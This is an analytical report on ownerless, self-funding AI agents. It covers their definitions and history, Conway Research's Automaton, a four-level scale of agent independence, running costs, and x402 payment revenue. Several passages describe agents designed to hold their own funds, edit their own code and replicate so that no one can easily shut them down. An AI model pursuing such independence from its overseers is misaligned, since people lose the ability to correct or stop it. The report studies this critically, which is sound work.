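# The economics of ownerless, self-funding AI agents: when they survive, when they run out of money, and how many may exist

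## What an ownerless, self-funding agent is

An AI agent is a program that uses a trained model to choose its next steps and software tools to carry them out. It can run code, browse the web, send messages or move money. Nearly every agent in use has an owner, a person or company that starts it, pays its bills, keeps what it earns and can switch it off. An ownerless, self-funding agent would have nobody in that role. It would hold its own money, rent its own computer, pay for its own use of a model, and keep running for as long as the money lasted.

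An agent is *ownerless* if no person or organisation can direct, repair or stop it, and nobody is entitled to its assets. It is *self-funding* if it pays all its running costs from its own earnings or from the return on its own assets. An agent can be one without the other. A trading bot that covers its server bill and sends the surplus to its developer is self-funding but owned. A program whose author has vanished, leaving a year of prepaid hosting, is ownerless but not self-funding. Its author was a *sponsor*, meaning anyone who supplies an agent with money or accounts, whether or not they direct it. Almost any agent needs a sponsor on its first day, so it is more useful to ask whether the agent lasts after that support ends. A *persistent agent* is an ownerless agent still acting a year after it last received a sponsor's support.

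Several things resemble an ownerless, self-funding agent without being one. The most common is an agent that pays for things on an owner's behalf. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Build OpenClaw agents that transact with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* describes an Amazon payment system in which a person sets up the wallet, approves the recipients and fixes the budget. The agent can then spend within a payment session, but it cannot create, extend or replace one.

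An agent that has its own wallet but also a human sponsor is harder to classify. Automaton, an agent template that the company Conway Research released in February 2026, gives every copy its own wallet and stops any copy that cannot pay. Yet TBPN Digest (2026), summarising an interview with Automaton's creator, Sigil Wen, reported that he was loading server credits $1,000 at a time and that the agents used them up within minutes. It also reported that he had maxed out his personal credit cards. Some of the agents may have been paying for that capacity, but Wen was still advancing the money for the servers they ran on.

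A smart contract is a program that is stored on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly) and runs when someone sends it a transaction. It can be ownerless and can hold money for years. But an ordinary smart contract contains no AI model, follows fixed rules, and has no running costs of its own, because whoever sends the transaction normally pays the fee.

### Where the idea came from

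The proposal is older than Bitcoin. In *autonomous agents*, a message to a mailing list for builders of privacy software, Back (1998) suggested a market in processor time, bandwidth and disk space where programs "must fund their own distribution". The programs could send their profits to their creators or spend them on spreading. Back also asked who would let such a program onto their machine, since one with enough money could pay for a series of break-ins.

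Bitcoin let programs hold money without a bank. Bitcoin Wiki's *Agent* credits the first description of a Bitcoin-using agent to a forum user called julz in 2011. Maxwell (2011), in *StorJ*, described a file-storage service that would charge by the day and by the byte, and use its revenue to rent hosting for copies of itself. Maxwell accepted that no program of the time could find new hosts unaided, so StorJ would buy that knowledge. A human would offer a script for installing the service somewhere new and cover the cost of the new copy. If the copy succeeded, the parent would repay the investor with interest and hand "control of the child to the child". In this report's terms, the new copy starts with a sponsor and becomes ownerless at the handover.

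The vocabulary took longer to settle. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*, a scholarly history of that term, traces it to "decentralized autonomous corporation", which spread in 2013. A year later Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, tried to sort out the terms in *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More* (Buterin, 2014). He described a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, as "automation at the center, humans at the edges", meaning that it has its own capital but needs people to do much of its work. The word now usually means a group that governs shared funds through smart contracts and votes. An autonomous agent, by contrast, needs no particular human, and possibly nobody knows it exists. His benign example was a cloud-computing business that starts on one rented server and rents more as its profits grow. He ranked such programs by versatility, from those that could rent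 only from a fixed list of providers, to those that could work out how to rent from any provider's website, to those that could upgrade their own software and enter new industries. He thought they were among the hardest things to build because they run in a hostile environment, where a dishonest host could seek out copies of the program and replace them with ones that cheat.

Language models made the middle of that scale look reachable, and Automaton is an attempt at it. According to Conway Research's *Automaton*, the project's own page, a person starts the program and gives it a name, a creator's address and a "genesis prompt" (its opening instruction). The program creates a wallet, gets access to Conway's services and enters a loop. On each turn, it sends the model its identity, credit balance and history, carries out the action the model chooses, and feeds back the result. Between turns,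 a scheduled process checks the agent's health and balance. The agent switches to cheaper models as its money runs down, and it can edit its own code. A successful agent can rent another machine, put money in a child agent's wallet and write the child's genesis prompt.

Bankless described the design as existing parts combined under one constraint, that the agent must earn enough to keep running. Buterin's public reply began "Bro, this is wrong." EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* reported that he worried mainly about lengthening the distance between human feedback and machine decisions. He also objected to calling such agents sovereign, since they still rely on centralised companies for their models and hosting. This second objection is largely factual, and the parts that make up an agent support it.

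### The parts, and what each depends on

The *model* produces the text in which the agent plans and gives commands. Running it is called inference, and providers usually bill for it by the text token, which is roughly a short word or part of a word. Conway Research lists models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, whose developers do not release the weights. An agent that uses one of these depends on a company that can raise the price, refuse the customer or retire the model. It could instead use a model with downloadable weights, but it would then need a host that offers that model or a machine powerful enough to run it.

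The *loop* is ordinary code that assembles each request, sends it to the model and executes the reply. It also keeps the agent's memory in files, because the model retains nothing between calls. The loop and files are on the *host machine*, usually a rented server, and whoever controls that machine can switch it off or copy its contents. Automaton runs on Conway Cloud, which requires no human account and takes payment in stablecoins. Automaton can therefore get its servers, inference and domain names through one company.

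A *wallet* is essentially a pair of cryptographic keys. The public key yields an address that can receive money, and the private key is a secret number that signs payments. Wallets suit programs because, as *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) points out, banks require identity documents that software cannot obtain, while anyone can generate a key pair. But anyone who copies the private key can spend the balance, and if every copy is lost, nobody can ever move the money.

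These agents hold most of their money in *stablecoins*, crypto tokens meant to hold the value of a currency. An agent that uses USDC, which follows the US dollar, doesn't have to cover expenses in dollars with an asset whose price fluctuates. But it depends on the issuer, Circle, which can block its address.

*x402* is a protocol that lets software pay for a web request. The American crypto exchange Coinbase released it in May 2025, according to API Evangelist's *x402*. Circle sets out the exchange:

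1. The agent requests a paid resource.
2. The server answers with the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", and states the price, the network and the address to pay.
3. The agent signs a payment and repeats the request with the signature attached.
4. The server verifies the payment, directly or through an intermediary called a facilitator, and returns the resource.

The protocol requires no account and makes very small payments practical. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, note that a standard online card charge in the United States is 2.9% plus 30 cents, which rules out a purchase worth a cent. A foundation with 40 members has governed the protocol since July 2026 (Linux Foundation, 2026). Its operation is more concentrated than its governance. BIIA's *x402 Foundation Launches Under Linux Foundation With 40 Members* warns that if Coinbase's facilitator went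 offline, most sellers could not verify payments until another took over. Jin and colleagues found 21 facilitators in the public index in August 2026.

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is an Ethereum standard for registering agents and recording feedback on them. It proposed three registries, for identity, reputation and independent checks of an agent's work. Registering creates a unique, tradable crypto token that points to a file describing the agent and how to reach it. *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026) reports that the identity and reputation registries have run on Ethereum since January 2026, but the developers have withdrawn the registry for independent checks to rework it. An agent can operate without registering, though registration helps customers find it. The file may be stored on an ordinary web server that shuts down long before the token disappears.

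### Four levels of independence

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful definition so far of a closely related idea. It defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that can sustain its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, and can plan and act without ongoing human participation. Such an agent has four properties: it works without real-time oversight; it gets and spends resources without a fixed human sponsor; it can move or copy itself, so that no single party can easily shut it down; and it can change its behaviour as conditions change. The paper describes four levels of progress towards such an agent, each adding to the one before.

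| Level | What the agent can do | What still stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carries out long tasks with tools, on a sponsor's accounts and money | The sponsor ends the process or revokes its credentials |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Holds and spends its own funds, with expected revenue at least equal to operating cost | A host shuts down the one machine or account it relies on, whatever its balance |
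| 3. Replication-persistent | Starts new copies and passes on its keys and memory | Others remove copies faster than it can make them |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also revises and tests its own strategies, tools and code | No single administrator can |

Qu and colleagues say that no fully self-sovereign agent exists today, and they do not assign a level to any named system. They count Truth Terminal (a chatbot with a social-media account and a crypto wallet) and Spore.fun (where agents reproduce and compete) as partial cases. They say most such systems have a single source of income, typically issuing joke-themed crypto tokens.

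Automaton has the wallet of Level 2, the copying function of Level 3 and the self-editing of Level 4, but there is no evidence that its copies meet the revenue condition of Level 2. In the interview that TBPN Digest summarised, Wen was deliberately vague about which ways of earning worked. Since the levels are cumulative, Automaton at its launch is probably best classed as a Level 1 system with some features of the higher levels. An individual copy shown to cover its costs would be at Level 2.

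The levels do not measure ownership, however. Qu and colleagues describe three ways to arrange the money when an agent multiplies: each copy keeps its own wallet, all copies share a wallet that the developer set up, or each copy pays the developer a share of its surplus. They expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. An agent under the third arrangement could reach Level 4 and still have someone entitled to part of its assets. Conversely, an abandoned agent that pays for its one server would be ownerless at only Level 2. They also use "persistent" to mean hard to shut down, whereas here it means having lasted a year without a sponsor.

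### Running, dormant and dead

An agent is *running* while its loop still calls the model and acts on the replies. It is *dormant* when it has stopped acting but its code and keys survive, so it could restart. It is *dead* when no usable copy of its code and keys remains.

An agent that runs out of money is dormant if a copy of it survives and dead if none does. Conway Research labels an agent "dead" at a zero balance, but its software also includes a command that lets the creator add funds, so an agent whose disk is intact is dormant. In the scheme the Bitcoin Wiki describes, the host deletes the account when the balance runs out, which deletes the agent too. To guard against this, Maxwell had already suggested storing a backup that activates only if the main copy dies.

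An agent's registration and wallet balance don't show whether it is still running. Suppose a registered agent has $40 of USDC in its wallet and has sent no transaction for three months. It may be running on prepaid server credit. It may be dormant, because the host suspended its account but kept the disk. Or it may be dead, because the host wiped the disk and the only copy of the private key, leaving the $40 in the wallet permanently. Even a new transaction wouldn't prove that the agent is running, since a person with a copy of the key could have signed it.

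Real records have the same ambiguity. Jin and colleagues sampled 605 wallets linked to registered agents that advertised tools for other software, and found that 445 of them, or 74%, had sent at least one successful transaction between January 1 and August 1, 2026. An agent that made one payment in January and then stopped running would still count. Where an agent had no separate wallet on record, they used the address of the registration's owner, so some of the activity may be a person's own. The other 160 wallets could include some linked to agents that were running but had no reason to pay for anything on a blockchain. Because the 74% measures wallets in use, the share of agents running could be well below it or, less plausibly, above it.

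### Why ownerlessness is hard to verify

Showing that an agent is ownerless requires showing that nobody else holds its keys, nobody can change its code and nobody has a claim on its money. A single intervention by an operator is enough to disprove this. An operator may go years without a reason to step in, so a long period without intervention does not prove that the agent is ownerless.

The first difficulty is that someone else may have a copy of the agent's keys. A blockchain records which key signed a payment, but not how many copies of that key exist. Whoever starts an agent on a machine they control could keep a copy. The host could take one too, as Amiller (2012), in *Talk:Agent*, argued against the early Bitcoin proposals. A program needs access to its private key to sign its own payments, and cryptographers had proved that there is no general way to hide a secret in a program from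 the machine running it. Amiller concluded that StorJ could safely rent storage from strangers but could not safely hire them to run a copy of itself.

Trusted hardware is the main answer to this. The Bitcoin Wiki describes a child agent that creates its key inside a protected part of the processor, which seals the key so that only the same code can use it. The parent checks a proof of this before sending any money. According to Xu, such a proof can establish that the code matches an expected fingerprint, that the protected environment is genuine, and that secrets such as private keys did not leak. This answers Amiller's objection for anyone who trusts the chip's maker, and it is probably the best evidence an outsider can get. But the approved code may contain a command that only its developer can use, so someone has to read the code. The proof also does not cover who pays for the machine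 or any private agreement about the proceeds.

Legal and registry records do not fill these gaps. Xu observes that an agent needs a legal entity to use ordinary finance, and that even an agent housed in a company or trust depends on human directors or beneficiaries. An agent that gets a bank account this way will usually stop being ownerless. Ethereum's published text of ERC-8004 says that whoever owns the identity token owns the agent, and Singh notes that an old identity can be sold together with its reputation. The token may belong to the agent's own wallet, but then we again need to know who holds the key to that wallet.

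Confirming that an agent funds itself is almost as hard as confirming that it has no owner. A $50 deposit looks the same on a blockchain whether it came from a customer or from a sponsor keeping the agent running. A sponsor who wanted to stay hidden could also pose as a customer and pay enough for the agent's services to cover the agent's bills.

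## What it costs to keep an agent running

An agent's *burn rate* is what it spends per day to keep running. Qu and colleagues divide it into five terms:

operating cost = inference + tools + hosting + transaction fees + retries

*Inference* is the fee for running the model. *Tools* are outside services such as web search. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, charges $10 per 1,000 searches, according to its price list, *Pricing*. It charges no fee for fetching a web page but bills the page's text as model input, about 2,500 tokens for an average page. *Hosting* is the rented server and its storage. Anthropic charges $0.05 an hour, or $1.20 a day, for a container (a small isolated environment that runs code). *Transaction fees* are the charges for recording payments on a blockchain. *Retries* are the inference and tool calls that an agent wastes on failed attempts.

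A provider's bill already includes failed calls, so adding the fifth term to it would count retries twice. Only a budget built up from planned work needs that term. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the agent needs 1/*p* attempts per success on average, and the overhead is *c*(1 − *p*)/*p*. Retries add a quarter to the cost of the work when the success rate is 80% and double it when the rate is 50%.

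Inference has three prices. The loop sends the model the agent's instructions and history again at every call, and a provider that has kept the processed text from the previous call (a *cache*) charges much less for reading it again. New input costs more, and output costs the most. So

daily inference cost = *N* × (*K* × *k* + *F* × *f* + *O* × *o*) ÷ 1,000,000

where *N* is the number of wake-ups per day, *K*, *F* and *O* are the cached, fresh and output text tokens per wake-up, and *k*, *f* and *o* are their prices per million. Caches expire. Anthropic keeps text for five minutes, or for an hour at a higher storage price, so an agent that sleeps for an hour may have to pay the full price to reload its history.

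### Three daily budgets

The number of text tokens an agent uses per wake-up is the hardest figure to estimate. Anthropic's example of a one-hour coding session uses 50,000 input text tokens, 40,000 of them cached, and 15,000 output text tokens. Cached reading accounts for 2 cents of the 52.5-cent total. But *Claude Opus 5.5* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also said cached reading makes up most of the cost of agentic work. A busy agent must therefore reread far more text than in the example, and the budgets below assume this.

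The hourly agent wakes 24 times a day. Each time, it makes about ten model calls, which together read 40,000 new input tokens and 250,000 cached ones and write 5,000. The all-day agent calls the model once a minute. Each call reads 60,000 cached tokens and 2,000 new ones and writes 500, for a daily total of 86.4 million cached tokens, 2.88 million new input tokens and 0.72 million output tokens.

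The cheap model is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose weights anyone can download. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* (Franzen, 2026) reports off-peak prices per million text tokens of $0.003 for cached input, $0.15 for fresh input and $0.60 for output. Prices double at peak times, which cover seven hours each weekday according to DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, so an agent that works around the clock pays about 21% more than the off-peak price on average. The frontier model is Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which costs $0.20 per million tokens for cached input, $5 for fresh input that the provider also stores in the cache, and $20 for output.

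| Cost per day | Hourly, V4.1-Flash | All day, V4.1-Flash | All day, Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | $0.28 | $1.36 | $46.08 |
| Tools | $0.24 | $2.40 | $2.40 |
| Hosting | $1.20 | $1.20 | $1.20 |
| Transaction fees | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Retries | $0.10 | $0.75 | $9.70 |
| **Total** | **$1.92** | **$5.81** | **$59.48** |
| Total for 30 days | $58 | $174 | $1,784 |

The tools line is based on one search per wake-up for the hourly agent and ten searches an hour for the others. Retries add 20% to inference and tool costs, and the figure for transaction fees is a nominal allowance.

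Inference is only 15% of the hourly agent's costs, so even a free model would save it little. Its largest expense is the server that keeps it available between wake-ups. The all-day agent on the cheap model spends more on searching than on inference. Inference dominates only for the frontier agent, at 77% of the total. Automaton switches to cheaper models as its balance falls. This could therefore cut its burn rate by about nine tenths if it had been working all day on a frontier model, but would save little if it was already on a cheap one.

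These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. Doubling the history that the all-day agent rereads would add $17.28 a day on Opus 5.5, but only about 31 cents on V4.1-Flash. One rough check is that cached reading would be 55% of the all-day inference bill at the prices of the previous model, Opus 5, which is in line with Anthropic's remark. Another is the operating cost that Qu and colleagues cite for MiniMax M2.5, another cheap model. It is about $1 an hour, or $24 a day, which falls between the two all-day totals.

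An ownerless agent may also have to pay more than the list price. Anthropic accepts payment by credit card and, for larger customers, by invoice, so an agent with only a crypto wallet would need a reseller that accepts crypto, such as OpenRouter, which Qu and colleagues mention.

An agent that uses an open-weight model can choose among providers. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 31 in October. One of them, Morph, charged $0.023 for fresh input, 85% less than DeepSeek's off-peak price, but $0.01 for cached input, more than three times as much as DeepSeek. The all-day agent would pay Morph $1.24 a day for inference, a saving of only 9%, so the advertised input price is a poor guide to its total bill.

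### Buying inference or renting a GPU

An agent can download a model's weights and run them on a rented GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computing, instead of buying inference by the text token. It then pays by the hour, whether or not it uses the chip. The table gives prices in dollars per hour. The memory sizes and the first two price columns are from overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* for November 14, 2026, which collects offers on the rental marketplaces RunPod and Vast.ai. The last column gives prices for November 28 from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

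| Nvidia chip | Memory | Cheapest offer | Typical offer | Implied market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 24 GB | $0.096 | $0.196 | – |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | $0.403 | $0.669 | – |
| H100 SXM | 80 GB | $2.135 | $2.836 | $2.95 |
| H200 | 140 GB | $1.976 | $4.607 | $6.88 |
| B200 | 179 GB | $5.98 | $11.26 | $9.52 |
| B300 | 269 GB | $6.94 | $10.627 | $10.85 |

In mid-October, an index of actual deals put the price of renting an H100 GPU at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

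V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, which take up 552 GB of memory at one byte each. A machine that also has room for working data needs about eight H100s. Renting them at $2.95 an hour each costs $566 a day, while the all-day agent can buy its inference for $1.36 a day. Renting breaks even only if the machine does the work of about 417 such agents, which means producing about 3,500 text tokens and reading about 14,000 new ones every second, day and night.

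Utilisation is the share of a machine's capacity that is in use. The break-even utilisation is the daily rent divided by what a provider would charge for everything the machine could produce in a day. If eight H100s could serve 1,000 all-day agents, renting them would be cheaper than paying the provider above 42% utilisation. If they could serve 500, the threshold would be 83%, and if they could serve fewer than 417, renting would never be cheaper. A single agent would use 0.1% of the 1,000-agent machine.

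A single agent doesn't save money by renting a smaller chip. The cheapest RTX 3090 costs $2.30 a day, which is more than the all-day agent spends on inference, and it has room only for a much smaller model. Renting can be cheaper for a group of agents that would otherwise use a frontier model. Thirteen all-day agents on Opus 5.5 spend more on inference than eight H100s cost, though the H100s would run a weaker model. Renting hardware also protects an agent from a provider retiring its model, but for a single agent this costs hundreds of times more than the inference.

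### How prices have moved

The research group Epoch AI measured how fast the price of reaching a fixed score on six benchmarks fell over three years. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all the scores, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last.

A newer study, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), found much slower declines, with prices halving every 1.10 years for economy models (47% a year) and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones (36% a year). Epoch AI tracked the cheapest model that reached a fixed level of performance, while Du tracked the price of a market tier, whose models improve over time. An agent gets something like Epoch AI's rate only if it keeps switching to newer, smaller models that can still do its job. If it always buys the current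 mid-tier model, it gets Du's mid-tier rate, but its work also improves.

In 2026, the average price customers paid fell faster than Du's rates. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reported that the average price per text token on OpenRouter dropped 83% between the weeks of January 5 and November 16, while paid use grew 44-fold and spending 7.6-fold. But the average also falls when customers switch to cheaper models. In November, 83% of the paid models on OpenRouter kept the same price all month, and the rest had 129 cuts and 123 rises, according to overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026). Much of the recent fall in the average was therefore probably due to switching, which would not lower costs for an agent that stays with one model.

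GPU rents fell in 2025, when Amazon cut the price of its rented Nvidia machines by up to 45%, but rose in 2026 while text-token prices fell (Phillips 2026, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*). In the last week of November, rents rose by 2.1% for the H100 and 14.7% for the H200. They may not keep rising. Brokers told The Information that some start-ups had rented more capacity than they needed (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*).

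Greater efficiency and a price war probably both contributed to the divergence, but they have different implications for the future costs of an agent that buys inference. DeepSeek (2026) attributes its lower prices to a design that uses only 8 billion parameters to read each text token and 16 billion to write one, and needs a quarter of the fast memory for its cache. Savings like these should last. Phillips argues that, in the price war, AI companies charge less than it costs them to provide the service, and that the gap is growing. If so, investors are subsidising the agent's inference, and its costs could jump when they stop. Either way, an agent that rented its own GPU in 2026 faced rising rents while its competitors' inference got cheaper.

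### Why a bill can rise while prices fall

The most direct reason is that an agent's model can become more expensive even as prices fall across the market. DeepSeek launched the predecessor of V4.1-Flash at $0.0028 for cached input, $0.14 for fresh input and $0.28 for output. By early September it charged $0.007, $0.22 and $0.66 off-peak, and twice that at peak times. The all-day agent's inference bill would have risen from $0.85 a day to $2.07, then fallen to $1.36 when V4.1-Flash arrived on September 10. Cheap models are especially prone to this. Over 90 days, 97% of the price changes on OpenRouter were for open-weight models, and a quarter of all changes were 50% or more, according to overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026). An agent therefore needs enough reserves to cover cost increases as well as weeks of poor revenue.

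A newer model may also use more text tokens. Opus 5.5 costs 20% less per text token than Opus 5, and Anthropic says typical work at default settings costs 40% less overall. But *Claude Opus 5.5* (Digital Matters, 2026) points out that the model costs more at maximum effort, where it reasons for longer before answering. Vonk adds that users can no longer turn this reasoning off to save money.

An agent's costs grow faster than the length of its tasks. Suppose each call adds *a* text tokens to the history and the agent never trims it. After *n* calls, it has reread *a* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 text tokens. If each call adds 2,500, the agent rereads 12.4 million in a task of 100 calls ($2.48 on Opus 5.5) and 49.8 million in a task of 200 calls ($9.95). Doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the cost of rereading, so tasks 1.6 times as long would cancel out the 60% cut in cached prices from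 Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. An agent can avoid this by summarising its history, at the risk of losing something it needs.

Finally, an agent's costs may rise if it takes on harder work. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running frontier-level models rose even as text-token prices fell. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, has argued that this burden will persist because recent gains depend on giving models more time to think. In a later analysis, Epoch AI agreed that the newest capabilities are expensive to use but argued that the price of any given capability soon drops. For an agent that sells the same simple service for years, that drop probably matters more. If its customers come to expect frontier-level work, however, it will keep paying the higher price of the newest capabilities.

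### Cheap models against capable ones

A cheap model that fails often can cost more per completed task than an expensive one. The cost of a completed task, including the money spent on failures, is the cost per attempt divided by the pass rate. Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model released on December 1, 2026, can be compared with Opus 5.5. Amazon (2026) reported that Ergo passed 65.4% of tasks on a coding test drawn from Amazon's own businesses, at an average cost of $1.41 per task. Opus 5.5 passed 85.3%. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) put Ergo's cost at a tenth of Opus 5.5's, which implies about $14.10 per task for Opus 5.5.

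| | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 65.4% | 58.6% | 85.3% |
| Cost per attempt | $1.41 | $1.58 | about $14.10 |
| Cost per completed task | $2.16 | $2.70 | about $16.53 |

Counting failures reduces Ergo's cost advantage over Opus 5.5 from 10-fold to 7.7-fold. Lower list prices explain only part of this advantage. *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists Ergo on Amazon's cloud at $1 for fresh input, $3 for output and $0.03 for cached input, between a quarter and about a seventh of Anthropic's prices. For its cost to be a tenth of Opus 5.5's before counting failures, Ergo must also have used fewer text tokens per task. A different effort setting for Opus 5.5 might have narrowed the gap.

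Cost per completed task is the right measure when jobs are plentiful and a failed attempt loses only the money spent on it. If jobs are scarce, the agent also loses the payment for each job it fails, and may owe a refund or lose some of its reputation. Opus 5.5 completes 19.9 more tasks per hundred than Ergo and costs $12.69 more per attempt, so it earns more per job than Ergo only when the payment plus the damage from failing exceeds about $64.

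An agent could also try Ergo first and use Opus 5.5 only when Ergo fails, at an average cost of $6.29 per job. If Opus 5.5 can do everything Ergo can, the pair would complete 85.3% of jobs, at $7.37 per completed job. But the agent has to recognise when Ergo has failed, which is easy when the job comes with an automatic test and much harder when the only judge is a customer who has already paid.

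Amazon built both Ergo and the test, so the result may be biased in Ergo's favor, and other tests give different gaps. On DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, Ergo scored 74.2% and Opus 5.5 scored 71.3%. On Amazon's test of very long tasks, Ergo passed 20.5% and Opus 5.5 passed 60.1%. If Ergo also cost a tenth as much per attempt there, its cost advantage per completed task would shrink from tenfold to 3.4-fold. Long, unsupervised tasks are closest to what an ownerless agent does, and it has no operator to notice when an attempt fails.

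## Who pays agents, and how much

An agent that wakes hourly and uses a cheap model costs about $58 to run for 30 days. An ownerless agent has to earn at least that much without signing a contract or opening a bank account. The x402 payment protocol requires neither, and its payments settle on public blockchains where anyone can count them, so its payment records are the best data on what such an agent could earn.

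### What sellers earn through x402

Jin and colleagues counted x402 payments in USDC on Base, Coinbase's blockchain, over the 30 days to August 3, 2026. They collected the transactions that known facilitators had sent, decoded the payer, recipient and amount, and kept those with a matching transfer of USDC. They found 11.64 million payments worth $639,049, from 16,892 buyers to 84,314 sellers. The average payment was 5.5 cents, and the average seller's revenue for the month was

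$639,049 ÷ 84,314 = $7.58

This would cover 13% of the hourly agent's budget.

The typical seller probably gets less, because a few large sellers pull the average up. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied every x402 payment on Base over 280 days, from September 17, 2025 to June 23, 2026. They also checked Coinbase's public catalogue of x402 services, where 25,163 listings shared only 811 payment addresses. Of these, 624 had received money, and their median lifetime revenue was $3.96. If we include the 187 that had received nothing, the median is probably little more than $1. Only 97 had taken in $100 or more, while the hourly agent would have spent $538 over the same period. The catalogue covers less than 1% of the addresses that received payments, but it lists the ones that openly offered a service.

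A "seller" in these counts is any address that received a payment, whether or not it belongs to an AI agent. The typical sellers named in Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* are ordinary companies. Firecrawl charges a cent per query to extract text from web pages, Browserbase sells browser sessions, and Freepik sells generated images. They also accept cards, and use x402 to reach developers and agents who want to try a tool without subscribing. One company can use several addresses, so the true average per seller may be higher than $7.58.

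Ling and colleagues found that payers of catalogued services stayed active for a median of 16 days, so an agent that sells through x402 has to keep finding new buyers.

### How much of the trade is real

Some of this revenue is money that sellers pay themselves, which is called *wash trading* when it is done to fake demand. In x402, an operator can fund many wallets, have them pay its own selling address, send the proceeds back to the wallet that funded them, and repeat. The facilitator usually covers the blockchain's fee for each payment. In one group of 337 linked wallets, 31.6 million payments brought the selling address $415,765, and 98% of that went back to the original funder. The operator was left $6,917 out of pocket, about two hundredths of a cent per payment. Ling and colleagues don't claim that this was deliberate, since a platform that manages its customers' wallets could leave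 a similar trail.

The motive is that public rankings order services by number of payments, and some crypto tokens are marketed on payment volume. The daily number of payments began its largest sustained fall of the 280 days when the largest facilitator started charging a fee on January 1, 2026, though some of the big fleets were winding down at about the same time.

Ling and colleagues sorted the payments by whether the money reached anyone outside the payer's own group of wallets:

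| Where the money went | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the same wallet, or around a completely closed group | 21% | 54% |
| To another wallet in a linked group that is not completely closed | 64% | 17% |
| Outside any group they could identify | 15% | 29% |

The last row is worth $12.8 million, but only $187,861 of it, or about $20,000 per 30 days, reached a service in the catalogue. The rest may include payments to private services and transfers between ordinary wallets.

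Other filters are simpler. Lucas Shin of Artemis Analytics, a data firm, flags wallets that repeatedly pay themselves or cycle funds between addresses. Levine reports that this cut one 30-day total from about $3 million to $1.6 million. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), from the blockchain-monitoring company TRM Labs, excludes addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers. These three screens cut the total from $52.7 million to $25.6 million. They can err in both directions. A fleet of 337 wallets could pass all three, while a new agent with nine genuine customers would fail the third.

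Hodge then estimated how much of the remaining money came from AI agents rather than ordinary scripts. A permissive test, which counted payers whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount, gave 7.5%. A strict test, which also required them to keep this up for months and either appear in a public agent registry or pay more than one seller, gave 0.6%. Both tests miss agents that buy the same service at the same price every time. They also measure agents only as buyers, but an agent that sells a service can fund itself just as well with payments from scripts and people.

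### Why the totals disagree

The table puts the published totals on a common 30-day basis.

| Count | Period | Blockchains | Payments removed | Total | Per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x402.org, cited by Levine | 30 days, undated | Not stated | None | $24M | $24M |
| Allium, cited by Levine | Same 30 days | Not stated | None | $3M | $3M |
| Artemis, cited by Levine | Same 30 days | Not stated | Wash trades | $1.6M | $1.6M |
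| Ling and colleagues | 280 days to June 23, 2026 | Base | None | $44.1M | $4.7M |
| Ling and colleagues | Same 280 days | Base | All within linked groups | $12.8M | $1.4M |
| Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026 | Base, Solana, Polygon | None | $52.7M | about $3.2M |
| Hodge | Same period | Base, Solana, Polygon | Three screens | $25.6M | about $1.6M |
| Jin and colleagues | 30 days to August 3, 2026 | Base | None | $0.64M | $0.64M |

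How much sellers could earn depended most on the date. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026) found that payments on Base and Solana peaked at over $2.7 million a day in late 2025, more than four times what Jin and colleagues found on Base in a whole month. Payments on Base averaged about $158,000 a day over the 280 days Ling and colleagues studied and $21,000 a day, or 86% less, in the month Jin and colleagues studied. Long-run averages therefore overstate what sellers could earn by the summer of 2026.

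The choice of blockchains explains much of the gap between the two largest cumulative totals. Ling and colleagues counted another $9.0 million on Solana, which brings their total to $53.2 million, close to Hodge's $52.7 million. Hodge's total is slightly lower even though it covers a longer period and a third blockchain, so the two counts probably used different lists of facilitators.

Filters for wash trades typically remove at least half of the payment value. If wash trades also made up half of the value in the month Jin and colleagues studied, about $320,000 would remain, split among an unknown number of genuine sellers.

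Levine doesn't explain the $24 million figure, but a loose counting rule can inflate a total. Ling and colleagues note that their total would be $42 billion instead of $44 million if they counted every USDC transfer from any address that ever relayed this type of payment.

Several of these sources have a commercial interest. x402.org is the protocol's own website, and Allium sells data through x402. Levine is an investment partner at a16z crypto, a venture capital firm that would gain from a growing market, so his preference for the lowest of his three figures is more credible. Hodge, whose employer sells compliance tools, concludes that agent payments will need "agentic compliance". The two academic teams have no obvious stake, and their data suggest that income from x402 does not currently support a typical seller.

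### Other sources of income

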